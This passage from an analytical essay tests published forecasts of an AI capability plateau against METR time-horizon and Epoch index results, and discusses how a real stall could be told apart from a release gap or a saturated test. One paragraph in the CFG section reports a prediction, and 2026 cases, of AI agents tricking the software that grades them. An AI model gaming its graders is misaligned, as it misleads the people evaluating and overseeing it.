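| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Never |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | December 2027 |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | June 2027 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | More than a month | April 2027 |

The plateau is 2 × 137 = 274 minutes, or 4 hours 34 minutes, which seems to have been rounded down to 4 hours.

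From the end of October 2025 to mid-2030 is 56 months, enough for eight doublings at the seven-month rate:

137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes ≈ 24.4 days

If each doubling takes 30% longer, the first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, or 43.3 months in all. The remaining 12.7 months cover about 0.64 of a fifth doubling, which would need 20 months:

137 × 2^4.64 ≈ 3,400 minutes ≈ 2.4 days

The 24 days are 24-hour days and come to 585 hours of human work, or 73 eight-hour working days. A month is likewise counted as about 730 hours, compared with METR's 167 hours of full-time work.

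This matters for the forecast that AI will complete month-long software projects by the end of 2030. If a month is 167 hours, the Progress Continues line reaches that length in mid-2029, and the forecast succeeds. The Progress Slows line reaches it in late 2033, so the forecast fails because of a delay. The forecast fails because of a stall only in the Progress Stalls scenario.

### METR's results

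In its January 2026 table, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, a central estimate of 320 minutes. A month later, the OECD published a scenario in which software tasks level off at 274 minutes, which is below that estimate.

That comparison is uncertain because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes and because METR had changed its task set. The OECD's baseline of 137 minutes matches METR's first estimate for GPT-5. On the larger task set that METR adopted in January, the same model scored 214 minutes.

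(Hobbs and colleagues also write that GPT-5 could complete tasks of 217 minutes, which could suggest that their baseline was out of date. It is more likely that somebody copied "2:17" as 217. They give GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. That is 5.3 times shorter than 137 minutes, in line with the usual ratio of four to six, but 8.3 times shorter than 217.)

A fairer version of the stall line doubles GPT-5's score on the new task set, which gives 428 minutes, or about seven hours.

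| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Above 274 minutes? | Above 428 minutes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Yes | Yes |

In March 2026, METR then published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which described a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures to help locate the point where its fitted curve crosses 50%, so the estimate depends more on the assumptions behind the fit.

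The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the fix. If the fix lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, it would be above the 4 hours (240 minutes) the OECD printed but below the 274 minutes it calculated. Whether Opus 4.5 had passed the OECD's threshold would then depend on whether the reader used the rounded figure or the calculated one.

The rounding doesn't matter for Opus 4.6, because its horizon is 2.6 times the original stall line and 1.7 times the fairer one. The model came out in the same month as the OECD's paper. Mythos Preview is even further above both lines, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

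Mythos Preview was also ahead of the OECD's faster scenarios. Progress Continues doesn't reach 16 hours until June 2027. Even Progress Accelerates, restarted from 214 minutes, would not reach it until January 2027, ten months after METR evaluated the model. If the second-hand report that frontier models now finish a week's work is right, they reached that level in 2026, while Progress Continues projects it for March 2028.

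### What the failed number rules out

There is strong evidence against a plateau at twice GPT-5's level on software tasks like METR's. That evidence bears less on the other six areas for which Hobbs and colleagues calculated a stall level.

| Area | Baseline | Observed doubling time | Stall level given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 1 day |
| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours |
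| Driving without human intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes |

In mathematics, the baseline comes from a mock version of AIME, a school competition. GPT-5 already answered 99.6% of the questions on the real competition correctly, so the test can hardly show whether progress has stalled or continued.

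FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems written by mathematicians, left more room for scores to rise. Hobbs and colleagues report that the best score rose from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, had corrected the problems in June after finding errors in 42% of the whole set. This score doesn't directly test the 3-hour plateau, because converting it into hours would require knowing how long people take to solve the problems. But it is very hard to reconcile with mathematical ability that has barely changed since 2025.

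Driving data can't yet distinguish a stall from continued progress. At one doubling every 20 months, the trend reaches the stall level only in mid-2027, and until then both scenarios predict the same results. A single new measurement of the best models on computer use could settle the question much sooner. If the four-month doubling time has held, a test at the end of 2026 should find a horizon of about 20 minutes, while a stall would leave it below four minutes.

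Progress in software and mathematics also fits a published variant of the stall, "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which systems improve at coding and mathematics but the gains don't spread to other kinds of work. In another variant, "Simple AI Agents", systems handle more complex tasks in fields with plenty of training data, such as software engineering, while general progress still largely stalls. A sceptic can fairly cite these variants, since they were published alongside the main scenario. But neither gives task lengths, so a horizon of 12 hours or 1,200 may be compatible with a narrow tool, and it is unclear how much progress in software would be too much for either variant.

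Progress could still stall at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances quickly until 2027 and then plateaus. METR's results so far count against the view that AI had reached its ceiling in late 2025, but not against that scenario or the prediction of a ceiling at 100 hours.

### CFG's "Plateau"

"Plateau", one of five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, runs from mid-2025 to 2029. CFG chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought and gave them no probabilities. The four main assumptions in "Plateau" are that developers use up the good data on the internet, AI agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest in ever-larger projects.

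The narrative has dates, so a reader can go through it claim by claim.

| CFG's claim | When | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding for massive data centres gets harder to secure | By early 2026 | Wrong for the largest companies |
| Coding agents become routine in software teams | Mid-2026 | Broadly right |
| The largest public models take well over 10²⁷ operations to train | Mid-2026 | Hard to check, because developers often keep this secret |
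| Capability progress has "further plateaued" | Late 2026 | Wrong for software tasks |
| One company makes a last attempt with five times more computing power | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

The claim about funding failed most clearly. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% from $410 billion. In CFG's story, some construction continued because companies had paid for the 2026 data centres before the downturn. But these plans date from after the first quarter of 2026, when new money should already have been scarce in that story.

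CFG was right about coding agents, as was almost everyone else. Its own "Big AI" scenario, in which agents become highly capable, also has AI systems transforming coding, so this success barely helps distinguish between the scenarios (the likelihood ratio is close to one).

Other claims are too vague to check. In CFG's story, models still "fumble basic physics questions" and answer that bowling balls float. But a standard ball displaces a little under 5.5 litres of water, so balls under about 12 pounds do float, and the answer is correct for them. Even with a better question, a reader would need to know how many wrong answers count as fumbling.

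CFG also predicted that AI agents would learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the task, and that this would hold back their abilities. Developers had trouble with misbehaving models in 2026, but one of those models was GPT-6.1 Astra, which people had expected to be a major improvement. Bad behaviour and rising capability can evidently occur together, so finding the behaviour CFG described doesn't confirm the plateau it was supposed to cause.

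From mid-2027, the scenario splits into two endings. In one, the last great training run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse and a new "AI winter" begins. In the other, the run succeeds and produces agents that work reliably for much longer, and rival developers soon catch up. The training run is the narrative's most important test of the stall, but its result can't count against the scenario because "Plateau" includes both outcomes. The result could still show which ending was closer.

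### Ruthenis's "A Bear Case"

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, posted on LessWrong on 5 March 2025, predicted that no known method of improving language models would lead to AGI. He expected progress to continue, but with steeply diminishing returns, and to have less and less to do with models becoming generally smarter. By the 2030s, he expected language models to be very useful tools with their own niches. He thought someone would eventually find a different approach that did lead to AGI, probably in the 2030s.

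One of his predictions was that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 five months later, and the evidence is mixed. Hobbs and colleagues report that GPT-5 could complete 26-minute coding tasks with 80% success, compared with two-minute tasks for the earlier GPT-4o. On LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, users didn't prefer GPT-5 to either GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

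Ruthenis had also said that future models would bring "meaningless benchmark jumps", so he had dismissed benchmark gains in advance as evidence against him. And he was predicting the effects of making models much larger. OpenAI never disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-5, but it charged $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, compared with $150 for GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, it didn't test his prediction.

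He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but added that it might take years. It took longer than his main guess and less time than his alternative. He also wrote that if AI solved mathematics altogether, which he doubted, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold, but he gave no test for whether AI had done so. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems in 2026, which is impressive but presumably falls short of solving mathematics.

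The evidence since then fits better with his claim that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning training, would not generalise well beyond tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models designed useless AI evaluations for METR even as their time horizons on checkable software tasks rose quickly, as he would have expected. But that is only one exercise, and a model that fails at it this year might succeed next year.

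His views on agents came closest to a prediction METR could test. He thought language models were still terrible at staying on target through long, complicated tasks. In the comments on his post, he expected more training to lengthen the horizons over which agents could work only very slightly, and to take steeply growing amounts of computing power. The horizon then more than tripled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, which came out six months apart, so "very slightly" was wrong on METR's measure. He may still be right about computing power, because developers were increasing theirs exponentially over the same period.

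Ruthenis also objected to METR's measure. He had looked at its benchmark and concluded that the tasks were unrealistically clean, with fewer ways to go wrong than real work. METR's researchers acknowledge such differences, and Naam's much shorter estimates for work inside AI companies are consistent with his conclusion. The objection is reasonable, but Ruthenis didn't name a messier test or say what result on it would surprise him.

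In the comments on *A Bear Case*, a reader asked Ruthenis what observations would change his mind, and he linked to a list of tests. Another reader complained that any AI that could pass them would practically be AGI already. Someone else defended the list because people have often named tasks as requiring general intelligence that AI later did without it. That commenter accepted that, as a result, nobody may be able to tell that AGI is close until the last moment. Passing the tests could show that Ruthenis was wrong, but probably too late for anyone to act on the result.

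Several readers gave the overall picture a probability of between about 60% and 80%. One gave 60% expressly so that people could evaluate it later, but that seems hard to do because the post contains many predictions and nobody said which of them had to come true.

Ruthenis was most cautious in his forecasts about investment. He refused to predict that the AI bubble would burst in 2025, 2026 or any other particular year, arguing that developers could keep up the hype for a very long time. CFG took more of a risk by predicting the investment drought for 2026, and was wrong. Ruthenis avoided that mistake, but the boom in spending isn't evidence for his view, because a crash would have fit it equally well.

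### Numbers and narratives

Hobbs and colleagues called their projections illustrative and arbitrarily set the plateau at exactly double the baseline, but a reader could see within months that the software line had failed. Problems with the task set and the rounding affected the result for one model, but the next model's result was clear. No capability claim in "Plateau" or "A Bear Case" has been as easy to judge.

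*Hurtling through 2026* describes the same experience with two predictions its author made in January 2026. The first, an estimate of the 50% time horizon on software tasks, already looked clearly too low by early March. The second was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author later decided that this prediction had also failed, but found the result more ambiguous on a closer look.

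The narratives better explain why a stall would happen. The OECD's line could fail without showing whether data, money or algorithms had held up better than expected. CFG's story depends on investors losing interest and Ruthenis's on the limits of language models, so a future stall could support only one of them. If spending collapsed in 2028 while each new training run still brought large gains, CFG would have been right about the cause but wrong about the date. If spending stayed high but the gains disappeared, that would support Ruthenis's explanation.

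Either narrative could have included a number. Ruthenis, for example, could have predicted that by the end of 2027 no language model would complete half of a set of eight-hour programming jobs from real companies, with the usual unclear instructions and untidy code. This prediction would still reflect his objection to clean benchmarks, and an optimist could bet against it.

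## Telling a stall from a gap between results

In the first months after AI progress stopped, published results would look much like those during an ordinary wait for the next model. Although one strong model was enough to cross the OECD's plateau, confirming a plateau takes more than one weak model, and observers have to decide how many flat results are enough. They also have to work out whether the systems have stopped improving or the test can no longer measure their improvement.

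### Why early results don't reveal the ceiling

Growth that eventually levels off often follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a maximum:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate, and *t₀* is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Epidemics often follow this curve, slowing as fewer people are left to infect. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (2026) applies the same formula to reports of newly published software flaws, which rise quickly and then level off as people lose interest.

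Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 changes very little:

y(t) ≈ L · exp(−k·t₀) · exp(k·t)

This is an ordinary exponential. The ceiling and the midpoint affect it only through the product L · exp(−k·t₀), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives the same early curve. If the quantity doubles every four months, a ceiling ten times higher needs a midpoint only 13 months later. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate and that product, but not the ceiling.

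The logistic curve falls below its exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% too low, and its growth rate has dropped by 10% as well. For a time horizon that starts out doubling every four months, the slowdown looks like this:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time | Time until the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
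| 1% | 0.01 doublings | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 0.15 doublings | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 0.42 doublings | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 1 doubling | 8 months | None |

Suppose the best horizon is 10 hours. That would be 0.15 doublings below the exponential if the ceiling were 100 hours, and 0.01 below if it were 1,000 hours. If individual models typically land 0.7 doublings above or below the trend, it would take about a hundred models at this stage to tell the two ceilings apart, and developers produce fewer than ten leading models a year.

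### A curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the time horizon might already be past the midpoint of a logistic curve. They fitted the curve to METR's horizons for 15 models that had led the field when they were released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but found a midpoint far in the future.

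The logistic curve typically missed the horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair. They checked each curve against the same data they had used to fit it, and the logistic curve has an extra parameter. They also minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

The choice of scale strongly affects the fit. A 10% error for GPT-5 is 14 minutes, but a 10% error for GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds, is a fraction of a second. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Measured in minutes, their horizons rose roughly in a straight line from late 2024, which a logistic curve can match because its middle is nearly straight.

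The longer record fits this curve badly, because the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve can only fall, and by the midpoint it should be half its early value. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's revised figures that growth in horizons instead sped up, from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, which can:

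horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its size and general training, and "reasoning" is what reasoning training adds. Each follows its own logistic curve, with fitted midpoints of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, reasoning kept the overall trend going as base ability levelled off, and growth will end unless another breakthrough arrives. A product of staggered logistic curves can provably grow roughly exponentially for a long time, then flatten after the last midpoint.

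The single curve failed quickly. A logistic curve's value at its midpoint is half its ceiling. GPT-5 scored 137 minutes two months after the fitted midpoint in June, so the curve was presumably below 137 minutes at the midpoint, and its ceiling was below about 274 minutes. The OECD's plateau was at almost exactly the same height, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed both with a horizon of about 12 hours. The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so its forecast was higher, but it was still too low. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's score on METR's newer tasks would have reached 10 to 11 hours by July, a level Opus 4.6 had already passed in February.

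Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who predicted too early that a trend would flatten. The runners-up are solar power forecasts that level off every year while installations keep growing, and repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would steady. The essay accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that it needn't end when somebody analyses it. That is right, though a list of failed predictions can't show how often such predictions fail. The essay's own example of air speed records includes a trend that did end, at about 3,500 km/h.

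For someone with no understanding of the process, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Counting from 2019, that gives AI another seven years as a median, and a 22% chance of less than two. (Under this rule, the chance that a trend of age *a* survives another *s* years is *a*/(*a* + *s*), and 7/9 is 78%.)

The answer depends heavily on the date from which the trend's age is counted. The essay says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and there is good evidence of a change around September 2024. By that count, the trend was 20 months old when the essay appeared in May 2026, and the chance of another change within two years was 55%, though that change could just as well be a further acceleration as a slowdown.

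Results from later models rule out a ceiling near four and a half hours, but they still fit a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours or 1,000. Ge and colleagues claimed only that a plateau was plausible, and they say data alone can't settle the matter. The shape of the chart can't show whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming, because that depends on the research.

### How long a stop would take to show

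This example roughly estimates how quickly a complete stop could be detected from results. It assumes that the horizon doubles every 4 months and a new leading model appears every 1.6 months, so each one should improve on the last by 0.4 doublings. It also assumes that individual results are normally distributed around the trend, with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings.

Progress then stops. The first result afterwards should be 0.4 doublings below the old trend, the second 0.8, and the *i*-th 0.4*i*. Each result has a likelihood ratio for a stop over a continued trend. For bell curves, the logarithm of this ratio is on average the squared shortfall divided by twice the variance. Logarithms of independent evidence add up, so after *n* results the expected total is:

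Σ (0.4*i*)² / (2 × 0.7²), for *i* = 1 to *n*

The first four terms are 0.16, 0.65, 1.47 and 2.61. The terms must add up to 3.0 for a ratio of 20 to 1. Three flat results give 2.3 and four give 4.9, so reaching that ratio takes about four flat results, or six months.

If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, each result would add only 0.23 doublings to the shortfall. Five results would reach 19 to 1, and a sixth, after nearly ten months, would pass 20 to 1.

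| Flat results | Months since the stop | Odds for a stop against four-month doubling | Odds for a stop against seven-month doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 134 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 8.0 | Over 1,000 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 6 | 9.6 | Over 1,000 to 1 | 128 to 1 |

In the fourth row, four flat results are very strong evidence against four-month doubling, but they favour a stop over seven-month doubling by only 5 to 1. *METR Time Horizons* expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Anyone who compared such a slowdown only with the fast trend could easily mistake it for a stop.

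These are averages, and individual cases vary by chance. In the four-month case, the evidence would still be below 20 to 1 about 27% of the time after four results and about 8% of the time after five.

Even evidence that favours a stall by 20 to 1 may not be enough to believe in one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance to a stall starting at some point in the next four years, spread evenly. The chance that it began in any particular half-year is then 0.75%, and evidence of 20 to 1 raises this to only 13%. Reaching 50% would take evidence of about 130 to 1. A sceptic who gave a stall a 60% chance over the same four years would start that half-year at 7.5%, and the same evidence of 20 to 1 would raise it to 62%. So two reasonable people can look at the same four releases and disagree about whether progress has stopped.

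Several of the assumptions make detection look quicker than it would be. The calculation treats the trend and the date of the stop as known, but observers have to estimate both from the same scattered results. They may also have few results to work with. When METR introduced its larger task set, for example, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

The calculation also treats every result as independent. But models share training methods and are tested on the same tasks, so one badly judged group of tasks could push several results in the same direction. Repeated attempts by the same model are also less informative than they seem. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

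A partial slowdown takes longer to detect than a complete stop. If progress fell to half its earlier speed, detecting the slowdown in the four-month case would take six results instead of four.

The most doubtful assumption is that results arrive steadily. Since September 2024, a new model has taken the lead on an index run by Epoch AI every 1.7 months on average, but the gaps ranged from 16 to 104 days. If progress really stopped, hardly any new model would take the lead. Observers would see weaker models, or none if developers didn't release disappointing ones. METR also says it may measure models late or skip some because its capacity is limited, so a few months without a new point on its chart could reflect that limit rather than a stall.

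### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI assumes:

expected score = σ( α · (C − D) )

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic function from METR's horizon calculation. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates *C*, *D* and α together from the scores, and benchmarks run on several models link the other benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

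The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to these. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and in November 2026 Epoch published a Bayesian version with better estimates of uncertainty.

Epoch AI first found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the earlier rate is uncertain because it relies on sparse data from before 2023. It later separated reasoning models from the rest, using data up to 1 September 2026, and found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up at about the same time, by 40% in October 2024, according to Epoch AI.

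Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit, a stronger test than Ge and colleagues could run. The index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics tests showed clear acceleration. The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't concentrated on.

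However, none of the eight curves had a ceiling. The slowest was a straight line, although one curve could bend downwards once. The comparison can therefore show that progress sped up in 2024, but it provides little evidence about whether progress is about to level off. The three measures that accelerated also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence about AI in general than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

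### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The idea spread well beyond the technical press. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote in its review of the year that the scaling laws, the regular gains from more data and computing power, "may be running out of puff".

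The reports had a real basis. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI scores it at 137.6. That was the best result for a model without reasoning, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Making models larger was no longer the quickest way to improve them.

But the claim of a slowdown was wrong about the frontier. The best score rose by six points between September and December 2024, about as much as models without reasoning gained in a year. GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning, scored two points above the trend for such models. The index can't be used to tell whether each extra dollar of computing was buying less improvement, because it doesn't include training costs.

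An observer would have had a better case for a stall nine months earlier. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4's 90% interval is wide, from about 121 to 130. GPT-4 was well above the trend when it came out, so part of the flat year was other developers catching up. Progress then sped up. The two-year window suggested earlier for a flatline would have prevented this false alarm, but would have meant a long wait if the stall had been real.

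### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and many people were disappointed. Some users asked for the older GPT-4o back, and critics such as Gary Marcus took the launch as support for their view that AI was hitting a wall.

On the index, GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI gives a fitted value of 150.07 for that day, and GPT-5 scored 150. That score is set by definition, but the benchmarks still determine GPT-5's distance from the other models, so the definition doesn't put it on the line. Epoch also included GPT-5 and its successors when fitting the line, which is a more serious problem. A straight line fitted to only the five earlier models that had taken the lead since September 2024 predicts 150.5, so GPT-5 fell short by half a point, or about two weeks of progress.

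Frequent releases partly explain the disappointment with GPT-5. It was 24 points above the original GPT-4, but only 2.5 above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The name led people to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released most of the improvement over GPT-4 in smaller steps.

The critics had some evidence. LMArena's users didn't prefer GPT-5 to older models, and the index leans towards the kinds of work that improved most. This lends support to the claim that ordinary conversations with AI had stopped getting much better, but not to the claim that AI had stopped improving at programming and mathematics.

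The months after the launch looked worse than the launch itself, because the best score rose by only 0.3 points between 7 August and 17 November, while the trend implied about four. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 153.1 on 18 November, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on 11 December, which put the best score back on the trend line. Someone who announced a stall in early November could have cited three months of nearly flat results but would have been proved wrong within six weeks.

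There was a similar gap in 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both came out in July with slightly lower scores. By 1 September, when Epoch AI took its data, Claude Fable 5 had led for 12 weeks. Both July models were still inside the 90% range that Epoch gives for the next leading model. The bottom of that range doesn't rise past Claude Fable 5's score until 17 September. So even if progress had stopped on 9 June, a new model that equalled the best score would have stayed within the range for more than three months.

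### When the test runs out first

So far, the flat results have come from tests that could have registered an improvement. A test can also run out of questions that the best models get wrong. This is called saturation, and it makes scores level off even if the models keep improving.

How long a benchmark stays useful depends on how steeply its scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks that differ in this way. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML. If models gain 14 points a year, that takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. The steeper benchmark separates models of similar ability better, but for less time.

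Because scores can't exceed 100%, gains on a benchmark shrink well before models reach that limit, even if their capability improves steadily. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. It treats this as evidence of diminishing returns, but steady progress could also produce shrinking gains. In Epoch's formula, equal steps in capability could take a model from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, with gains of 23, 15 and 7 points. Returns on spending may still be diminishing, but showing this requires a test on which scores are still well below 100%.

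METR's horizon is measured in hours, so it has no maximum in principle, but measuring it requires tasks long enough for the best models to fail. METR (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less, and its 16-hour limit on reliable measurements comes from the same shortage of long tasks. Globaia's summary of METR's chart puts the latest point at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, just past that limit.

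If METR had kept the same tasks and reported "at least 16 hours" for each new model, a careless reader could have plotted a flat line even though each model was better than the last. METR has since added much longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, who had thought it would be difficult to go beyond 30 hours, warn that longer tasks may not get harder for AI at the same rate as the current ones. If difficulty rises more steeply beyond 30 hours, the horizon will grow more slowly even though the models are improving as fast as before. If it rises less steeply, the horizon could rise quickly without much real progress.

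They suggest plotting the models' estimated ability directly, without converting it to hours. So far the resulting chart looks nearly the same as METR's. If the two charts diverged on longer tasks, a flattening time horizon might be due to the conversion to hours rather than the models.

A nearly saturated test can show that a model has passed a forecast level without showing whether progress has stalled. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long a task the model could handle without writing out its reasoning. Astra nearly saturated the tasks, so the paper could only place its horizon between eight minutes and an hour. That whole range is above the researchers' earlier median forecast, which was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. But the range spans almost three doublings, so at one doubling every four months, a stall of nearly a year could go undetected.

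The level at which scores flatten helps distinguish a stall from a test that has become too easy. If the best models from several developers bunch together at 97%, the test probably can't measure further progress. A real stall is much more likely if they bunch at 60% on questions that experts can answer, and other tests with room for higher scores flatten too. Faulty questions complicate this by lowering the highest score a perfect model could get. If 30% of the answer key were wrong, scores would stop near 70%, which could be mistaken for a limit of the AI.

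Epoch guards against saturated tests by including a model in its index only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, so a model too strong for almost every benchmark would get no index score. A forecaster who uses a single test could write a similar rule into the resolution criterion. Once the best model passes 90% of the tasks, later results on that test would not count as evidence of a stall, and the forecast would move to a harder test that both sides chose at the start.

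## What a forecast loses when its boundary moves

Switching to a harder test does no damage if both sides chose it at the start, but it does a lot if a forecaster picks it after AI has passed the easier one, keeps the original claim and stays just as confident. People usually accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts in this way, but forecasters who expect rapid progress can do it too, by moving a date or loosening a definition.

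### What a forecast forbids

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that the more a statement rules out, the more it tells us about the world. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" rules out nothing, so no weather can refute it and nobody learns anything from it. "It will rain at noon tomorrow" is riskier and more useful because it rules out a dry noon. A forecast's predictive content is how much it rules out. The plateau the OECD described for software tasks ruled out a lot, so a single strong model could refute it.

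A forecast that rules out more is less likely to be right. A forecast that AI won't complete month-long software projects by the end of 2030 rules out everything the same forecast for 2027 does, plus AI reaching that ability in the following three years. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he and his co-authors saw value in specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

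Popper also pointed out that observation can never refute some claims. No number of black ravens can refute "There is a white raven somewhere." "AI will stop before something" has the same form, since it means only that there is some capability AI will never reach. Like the optimist's "eventually", this claim can't be refuted, because there will always be something AI can't do yet. It is compatible both with a stall tomorrow and with AI doing nearly every job by 2035.

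Strictly speaking, events can't refute a probability either. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance can respond to its happening by saying that one in ten such events happen. Likelihood ratios deal with this by comparing how probable rival hypotheses made the outcome. The probabilities a hypothesis assigns to the possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so it can only make one outcome more likely by making others less likely. If it gives every outcome the same probability as its rival does, no outcome can be evidence for one over the other.

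### Three arrivals

Suppose a sceptic is 80% confident that AI has reached its limits, and names the next capability that it won't reach. If the sceptic is right about the stall, the capability has a 10% chance of arriving within the year anyway. If the earlier trend continues, it has a 70% chance. (These numbers are invented.)

The capability arrives, which is seven times as likely under the trend as under a stall, so the sceptic's odds of 4 to 1 for a stall become 4 to 7, or a 36% chance. The sceptic then names a second capability and a third, each as likely as the first to arrive under the trend and under a stall, and AI reaches each within a year.

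| Arrivals so far | Evidence for the trend | Belief in a stall after updating | Belief of a sceptic who starts again each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 7 to 1 | 36% | 80% |
| 2 | 49 to 1 | 7.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 343 to 1 | 1.2% | 80% |

The sceptic who returns to 80% after each of the three arrivals has discarded evidence of 343 to 1 against their view. To end at 80% while counting that evidence, they would have had to start at 99.93%, much more confident than their original forecast.

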